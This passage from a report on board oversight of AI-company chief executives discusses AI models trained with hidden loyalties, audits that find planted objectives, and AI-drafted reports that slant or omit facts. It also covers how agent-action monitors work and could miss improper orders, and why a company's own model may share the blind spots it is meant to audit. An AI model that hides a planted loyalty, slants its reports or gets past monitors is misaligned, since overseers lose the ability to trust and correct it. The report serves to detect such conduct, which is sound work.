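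Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying samples of the data were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it also flagged more harmless samples as that share fell. Similarly, in the earlier *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a planted objective. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.

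If a board suspects its chief executive, it knows whose name to test for, and knowing the name helped the auditors. But the best evidence is in the training data, which the chief executive's staff hold, so directors would need an outside specialist with a right to see it. The embedded evaluators now entering AI companies could do this work if their contracts covered it.

Nobody has publicly shown an AI system slanting reports in favour of a chief executive, a loyalty passing from one model to the next, or a chief executive trying to install such a loyalty. The models in these experiments were much smaller than those the leading companies use, and the loyalty was crude. A more capable model might hide a loyalty better, but detection tools might also improve and find it sooner.

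### Fewer human witnesses

Cynthia Cooper's auditors found WorldCom's false accounts, two young employees saw inside Theranos's laboratory, and Mira Murati kept screenshots. They all knew something that the chief executive or another executive would have preferred to hide, and they could choose to speak up. If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will be in that position.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads when it can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. None of the work ran without people, and more than 90% was at that level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.

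Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was the main judge of how much Claude did. Ratings by staff might not have been much better. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, thought a survey of the company's employees provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. A director who wanted to know how many people still see the important work would do better to pick ten recent projects at random and ask who had read the results.

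According to the same figures, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring system checks each action before an agent takes it. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Whoever decides how the system picks those 50 controls which records human reviewers see. A monitor designed to catch agents that disobey might not flag an agent that carries out an improper order from a senior executive.

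The remaining staff cannot read everything AI systems write. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian summary of an internal Anthropic study, reports that reading all of Claude's output from interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams. Junior staff also fell from 27% to 9% of the company's new technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. Junior employees are among the most likely to tell directors about an odd instruction.

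Anthropic's total staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company has more potential witnesses than before, though each probably sees a smaller share of what happens. People also still direct the AI agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated inside the company for 11 weeks and found that people remained in control of the research, but that fully autonomous work might soon matter more.

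Outside investigators can replace some of the lost witnesses, but they may not be free to publish what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from Anthropic's directors, who could ask METR for the full version.

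### An AI analyst that works for the board

The year-round access to company records that Sharpe proposes would be more useful to part-time directors if an AI analyst searched the records for them. A board committee would choose the system, write its standing instructions and give it read-only access. An outside firm would hold the logs so that the chief executive could not see what directors had asked.

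The analyst would be most useful for comparing the board pack with the records behind it and listing what the pack left out. The committee could also ask it every month who gained access to an unreleased model, which safety tests the company postponed, and who left the safety teams.

Directors would have to limit what they asked the analyst for. If it checked 10,000 records a month and wrongly flagged 1%, it would produce 100 false alarms, far more than a part-time committee could follow up. Someone would have to sort them, and if that person worked for the chief executive, the chief executive could again filter what reaches the board. An ombudsperson appointed by the board would be a better choice.

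An account that can read almost everything is a serious security risk, especially at a company whose models are worth stealing. Employees may also write less frankly if they think directors' software is reading their messages. A chief executive could reasonably object on both grounds. The committee could address much of this by excluding private messages and starting with incident reports, access records and staffing changes.

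A dangerous chief executive who knew about the analyst would try to hide evidence from it, by phoning instead of writing or by moving work to a system it could not read. This would be less convenient and might also leave a trace. The analyst could report that a project had stopped producing records, and directors could then ask people why.

### A seeded-fact test

Directors can test an AI system that drafts their reports by checking whether the reports include unwelcome facts they already know. Suppose a committee has learned of ten such facts from an audit, its own visits and conversations with staff. It tells nobody in management and waits for the next report. If the system omits each fact independently with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%.

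A system that omitted each fact with probability 0.1 would be harder to catch. The committee would have a 65% chance of catching it by checking ten facts, and would need to check 29 for a 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that each omission is independent of the others. A system instructed to hide one subject would leave out everything about it and report the rest accurately. Checking whether its reports include ten facts about software failures would then not reveal that it was concealing the chief executive's access to unreleased models. Directors should choose facts from the areas that worry them most, where one or two may be enough.

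The test also works only if neither the system nor the people editing its work can tell which facts the board knows. If the committee learned of an incident from a hotline report that the chief executive also read, the chief executive would make sure the incident appeared in the board's report. So directors must already have an independent source of information to use the test.

The hardest assumption to meet is that an honest report would contain all ten facts. Any summary leaves things out, and some of the ten may seem minor beside the rest of the quarter. If an honest system omitted each fact with probability 0.1, it would leave out at least one, and so fail the test, 65% of the time. A single missing fact would be more likely from that system than from a slanted one that omits each fact with probability 0.3, but three missing facts would be between four and five times as likely from the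 slanted system. Directors should therefore count the omissions and compare the number with that from an earlier quarter, or from a report that a different system drafts from the same records.

They could also plant invented facts instead of using real ones. But a false incident in live safety records could mislead an engineer, so it would be safer to use copies of the records and the system. Someone could give the copied system different instructions from the original, but the outside firm that holds the logs could check that the instructions match.

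With a copy of the system, the committee could run a sharper test. It could prepare two sets of records that are identical except that the chief asked for a safety check to be skipped in one and the head of sales did in the other. If, over many attempts, the system reported the request less often when it came from the chief, ordinary carelessness would not explain the difference. Lamerton and Roger used a similar comparison. Auditors who knew both the favoured politician and what triggered the behaviour elicited it in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% when they substituted other politicians.

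None of these tests shows who is responsible for an omission. It could come from the system's instructions, its training, a human editor or poor summarising by the system, and directors would need the logs and earlier drafts to find out which.

### When the company's own model does the checking

At an AI company, the obvious choice for a board analyst is the company's own model, because it is likely to be the most capable one available and using it keeps secret records inside the company. But if the chief executive had secretly made the model loyal to him or her, the board would be asking that same model to look for the chief executive's misconduct. The problem goes beyond directors' papers, since Rai reports that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits.

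Some research suggests that related models can share blind spots. MINT Lab's *Alignment and Control* (2026) discusses work by Fornasiere and colleagues on "oracles", AI models trained to describe what is happening inside another model. An oracle built from the model it examines can miss behaviour that the two have in common, and if it is reused, it repeats the mistake in every audit. The risk is smaller when the behaviour came from an identifiable late stage of training, because researchers can build the oracle from a version of the model that predates that stage.

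Using the company's own model is acceptable for some purposes. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That seems reasonable for a study of how fast research is moving, but it would be a poor choice for a study of whether the models favour Anthropic's chief executive.

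A board could instead use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to run, on machines that an outside firm controls. It would probably be less capable, but counting postponed tests does not require the most capable model. It might have its own biases, but they would be unlikely to favour this particular chief executive. The committee could then run both systems on the same records and look into any disagreement. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), which used a jury of AI models to judge whether news summaries were slanted, checked the jury's verdicts against human experts because such a jury may have blind spots. Directors could do the same with a sample of the analyst's work.

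### Whether directors may rely on AI output

A lawyers' article on Mondaq argues that an AI system is not a "person" under section 141(e), Delaware's rule on when directors may rely on reports, so directors have to rely on the people who use and check its output. California's statute lists the people whose reports directors may rely on, and The National Law Review raises the question of whether an AI report qualifies. No court seems to have settled the question.

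On the Mondaq reading, a director who acts on a chatbot's analysis may have no protection, but would probably be protected if the same text had the finance chief's name on it. That is sensible if the finance chief has checked the analysis. But a busy executive may sign a long AI draft after reading only its summary, and the signature would protect the directors without making the report more reliable. Directors could ask whoever signs to state which records that person read.

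The duty of oversight gives boards reason to do more testing. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises that relying on an AI system's untested output cannot replace the board's own judgment. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) adds that where AI does part of a company's monitoring, directors need not understand how it works or expect it to be perfect, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that it is often difficult to tell why such a system behaves as it does, which makes validation and supervision harder. A seeded-fact test avoids some of that difficulty, because directors can see what a report left out without knowing why the system omitted it.

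A bad test result or an alarm from their own analyst would be a red flag that directors had to act on, which may deter some boards from arranging such checks. But as AI systems become cheaper, shareholders may begin to ask why directors who had a legal right to the company's records never used one to read them.

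## Telling a dangerous chief from a secretive or unpopular one

Directors may learn a worrying fact about their chief from an AI analyst, an ombudsperson or an engineer, but most such facts fit several kinds of chief. A dangerous chief hides a plan to override safety limits or seize power. A concealer slightly distorts the truth out of habit, to avoid an argument or to look good, and has no larger plan. A blunt chief makes enemies by telling people things they do not want to hear, and some of those enemies complain to directors. An optimist believes the good news in the board pack and is often wrong.

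Chiefs mix these traits and can drift from one into another. *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (Schrand and Zechman, 2012) examined 49 companies that the American securities regulator had disciplined over their accounts. In about three-quarters of the cases, the first misstatement seemed to reflect optimism and was not necessarily deliberate. When the results they hoped for did not arrive, the executives were more likely to misstate later figures knowingly.

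The table gives a judgement of how likely each kind of chief is to show six signs. Nobody has measured these rates.

| Sign | Dangerous chief | Concealer | Blunt chief | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts differ between listeners | Likely, perhaps on few subjects | Very likely, on many | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Board learns of major events from outside | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
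| Chief obstructs contact with staff | Likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Heads of control functions leave | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible |
| Chief presses critical directors to go | Likely | Possible, in private | Likely, in the open | Unlikely |
| Permissions over key systems change quietly | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, to save time |

A chief executive who was carefully planning something harmful would be truthful about everything else, so differing accounts and late news are better evidence of secrecy than of danger. Directors who collect examples of concealment can therefore become quite sure that their chief hides things without learning much about why.

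### Differing accounts and late news

A blunt chief tends to tell everyone the same thing, and an optimist makes the same mistake in front of every audience. An account that changes with the listener, like the one Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel, is therefore evidence against both bluntness and optimism. The topics on which a chief's accounts differ may then help to distinguish a secretive chief from a dangerous one. A secretive chief will probably vary the story about pay, hiring, launches and who said what about whom. A dangerous chief has most reason to vary it about who can use an unreleased model or what a safety limit requires, though some will also lie about trivial things.

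Honest people's accounts differ too. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice. Of the details they dropped the second time, 93% were accurate, as were 87% of those they added, but only 49% of the details were accurate where they contradicted themselves. The experiment compared each person's two accounts, so the figures may not apply to differences between two executives. Still, directors should probably worry much more about a flat contradiction than about a detail that only one executive mentions.

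Learning of an incident from outside is weaker evidence, since any of the four chiefs could fail to mention one to the board. The optimist might have thought it minor, and the blunt chief might find reporting to directors tiresome. Directors can ask when the chief found out and whom the chief told before the board heard. If the chief briefed a large investor a week before then, forgetfulness is a poor explanation.

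### Departures

Researchers have measured departures better than the other signs, though mostly as predictors of false accounts. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, studied independent directors who left American companies unexpectedly. On their main measures, a departure was unexpected if someone of the director's age and workload had a better than 75% chance of staying another year. In the 12 months after such a departure, a company was 0.4 percentage points more likely to correct its published accounts because of irregularities, compared with an average of 1.57%. That is an increase of about a quarter, but roughly 98 in 100 companies that lost a director this way made no such correction. The chance of a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud rose by 0.9 points from an average of 3.78%.

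Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found that bad events were no more common after a director died. This suggests that the other directors left because they saw trouble coming, and that their leaving did not cause it. In *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle*, Jezer-Morton describes similar evidence from Desmond Tsang and colleagues, who found that outside directors left companies at abnormally high rates while a fraud was still secret, especially if the fraud was severe or the board met often. Tsang's team did not ask the directors why they had left. Research cited by Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that departing directors generally do not give their true reasons in public, so the remaining directors should call them and ask.

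There are no comparable figures for heads of compliance or safety, and legal chiefs leave too often for one departure to mean much. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Short tenure of external hires driving turnover among Fortune 500 general counsel* counts 67 departures in 2025, 22 after less than three years. Bloomberg Government's *Boards Build Trust in Strategic GCs With ‘Pre-Mortems,’ Planning* attributes early exits mainly to changes of leadership and mismatched expectations. If each of a company's five control function heads had the same 13% chance of leaving in a year, independently of the others, about half of all companies would lose at least one in any given year, and about one in eight would lose two or more. A board that treated two departures in a year as a warning sign would therefore often suspect an ordinary chief.

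A finance chief's departure can even cause the errors that follow it. *How Resilient Are Firms’ Financial Reporting Processes to the Sudden Loss* (2025) found that when a finance chief died suddenly, the chance of a late filing or a later correction to the accounts doubled over the next year. Those deaths had nothing to do with the chief executive's honesty, so mistakes that directors find after a finance chief resigns may also result from the vacancy.

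How the chief fills the vacancy is probably more informative. Elizabeth Holmes fired Theranos's finance chief, Henry Mosley, and the company then went without one, leaving nobody to watch its finances, according to CFO Brew (2025). Carreyrou writes that Mosley had just objected to misleading demonstrations for investors. A blunt chief who has quarrelled with a finance chief still needs a good replacement. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for leaving the post empty or giving it to a loyal subordinate with half the experience.

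### Obstruction, pressure and permissions

Honest chiefs also resist directors who want to talk to staff, so a chief's reason for resisting is worth testing. A chief who fears disruption should accept a fixed quarterly schedule of meetings. A more specific warning sign is a chief who lets directors meet anyone in sales or finance but always finds a reason to keep them from the person who manages access to the models.

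Chiefs also commonly put pressure on critical directors, and a blunt chief may tell the whole board that one of its members should go. Misreporting colleagues' opinions to force a director out, as Toner accused Altman of doing, would suggest a concealer or a dangerous chief. The choice of target may help a little in telling these two apart, since a concealer wants to remove whoever has caught them out, while a dangerous chief gains most from removing the director who understands the technical controls.

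Quiet changes to permissions are the best evidence of danger on the list because they affect what the chief will be able to do. In 2023 Gary Wang, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, testified that its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had him change the exchange's software in 2019 to favour Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried owned. The change let Alameda run a negative balance, which ordinary customers could not do. Alameda then spent billions of dollars of customers' money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Evidence of the change was in the code for three years, but FTX had almost no independent oversight.

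This sign has no published error rate either, and it would produce false alarms because engineers change permissions constantly. A change that benefits the chief may also come from someone else. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval. Directors can check who approved a change, whether it has an expiry date, and whether it gives access to whoever holds a particular job or to a named person.

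### Lie detection and personality tests

Directors can't reliably identify a dangerous chief by watching the chief answer questions, because people are poor at detecting lies. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites an analysis of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 people judged whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time, and neither training nor experience helped much. Suppose that 5% of chiefs are dangerous, as in the earlier example, and that only dangerous chiefs lie. If directors were right 54% of the time about both honest and lying chiefs, judging a chief to be lying would raise the chance that the chief is dangerous from 5% to just under 6%. But concealers lie too, so even a perfect lie detector would not distinguish them from dangerous chiefs.

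Software can detect deception in executives' speech somewhat better than chance. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, analysed the words that chief executives and finance chiefs used in calls with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious enough correction to the accounts it covered. On calls not used to build them, the models beat a random guess by 6% to 16%. The labels don't reliably separate deception from optimism, because an optimist's accounts may also need correcting. A chief could also learn to avoid the telltale words, or have someone else write the answers.

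Personality measures are less relevant to what a board needs to know. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, scored 111 chiefs of computer companies for narcissism, using indirect signs such as the prominence of their photograph in the annual report and how far their pay exceeded the next executive's. The more narcissistic chiefs made bolder moves and had bigger wins and losses, but their companies did no better or worse overall. Boards often choose chiefs for that sort of boldness. Ilya Sutskever made a similar point about AI companies in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be very good at handling power, and compared the choice to one between politicians. If he is right, skill at handling power would hardly distinguish a dangerous chief from the other candidates.

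### Rivals and shared sources

Some warnings about a chief come from executives who want the chief's job or have lost an argument with the chief. They have a reason to describe a blunt chief as dangerous, and they know which incidents sound worst. Directors can ask such an executive who would disagree with the account, then speak to that person. They can also ask what evidence would clear the chief. Someone with an honest worry can usually name some, though a clever rival could too.

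Directors should record who saw or heard each alleged event firsthand, and count those people rather than the complainants. If they had done this with Sutskever's memo, Murati's name would have appeared beside most entries. Sutskever also thought he had probably shown her the finished memo before he sent it, though he did not clearly remember. If so, asking her to confirm it would have added almost nothing. Directors should count reassurances the same way, because five executives who say the safety tests are on schedule may all have read it in one email from the chief's office.

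### The cost of watching

A chief who learns that directors are collecting evidence will probably tell them less. Adams and Ferreira's model predicts this even of honest chiefs, because they value control. An optimist may stop sharing early worries and start having a lawyer check what they tell the board, and a blunt chief may decide that the board has taken a rival's side. Both then look more like chiefs who are hiding something, so some of the evidence the directors collect is a reaction to their own inquiry.

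A dangerous chief learns which signs to avoid. Some reassuring signs are easy to fake, since anyone can rehearse a consistent story or negotiate a friendly resignation letter. A change of access is harder to hide, because the chief needs the access for the plan to work and someone has to grant it.

Directors can avoid much of this harm by starting checks before they suspect anyone and applying the same checks to every chief. A new chief who learns on the first day that a committee reviews access records each month has no reason to take offence. If the board starts the reviews only after a complaint, the chief can infer that someone complained.

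### Inquiries that help whatever the answer

Asking two officers the same question separately is easy, but agreement between them proves less than most people assume. Granhag, Stromwall and Jonsson interrogated 10 pairs of people who had invented an alibi and 10 pairs who were telling the truth, and the lying partners agreed with each other more than the truthful ones did. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016) explain in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* that people who plan to lie together prepare short, vague stories that match, while truthful people rely on memory and give more detail. Two executives who answer a director in the same words may have rehearsed, or may just have read the same board paper.

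Unexpected questions are better at exposing lies. Parkhouse and Ormerod describe an experiment in which interviewers asked pairs of people about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had made the lunch up, but they contradicted each other more than the honest pairs only when asked for details such as where they had sat in relation to the front door. Vernham and colleagues report a study in which unexpected questions separated liars from truth-tellers with 60% to 80% accuracy. A director could ask each officer who first suggested postponing a safety test and who else was in the room.

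Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether interviewers can tell who is lying. They sent 60 students to collect boxes around a campus and had another 60 pretend to have done so. Interviewers who asked unexpected questions were no better than chance at identifying the pretenders. People who later read the transcripts did better when these included unexpected questions, especially ones about places and times. One director should therefore ask the questions and another should read the notes afterwards. The students had £5 at stake, and an experienced executive would probably lie better than they did.

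If the officers agree on the details and the records support them, the director learns how the company decides to postpone a test. If they honestly disagree, the director has found a decision that nobody properly recorded.

Directors can also read a random sample of raw records. This shows whether the quarterly summaries are fair, but it will rarely catch a single hidden act. If a company makes 2,000 permission changes in a quarter and one is improper, a sample of 50 has only a 2.5% chance of including it. To catch rare acts, the committee should read every record in a narrow category, such as changes that gave a senior executive or their staff access to an unreleased model.

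To help tell an optimist from a concealer, the board can ask the chief for a few predictions with numbers and dates, including when safety tests will finish, and compare them with what happened. An optimist will miss many of them but admit it when asked, while a concealer is more likely to redefine the target or let the subject drop. In both cases, directors learn how far to discount the chief's next forecast.

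A director can talk privately with every head of a control function who leaves, whatever the reason. Directors can then compare what they hear from those who left for a better job with what they hear from the others.

The committee can also require a second person, outside the chief's line of command, to approve any access to an unreleased model. It can ask each month who requested an exception. The approval rule delays an honest chief slightly, but a dangerous chief has to persuade someone else, who can then tell the board about the request.
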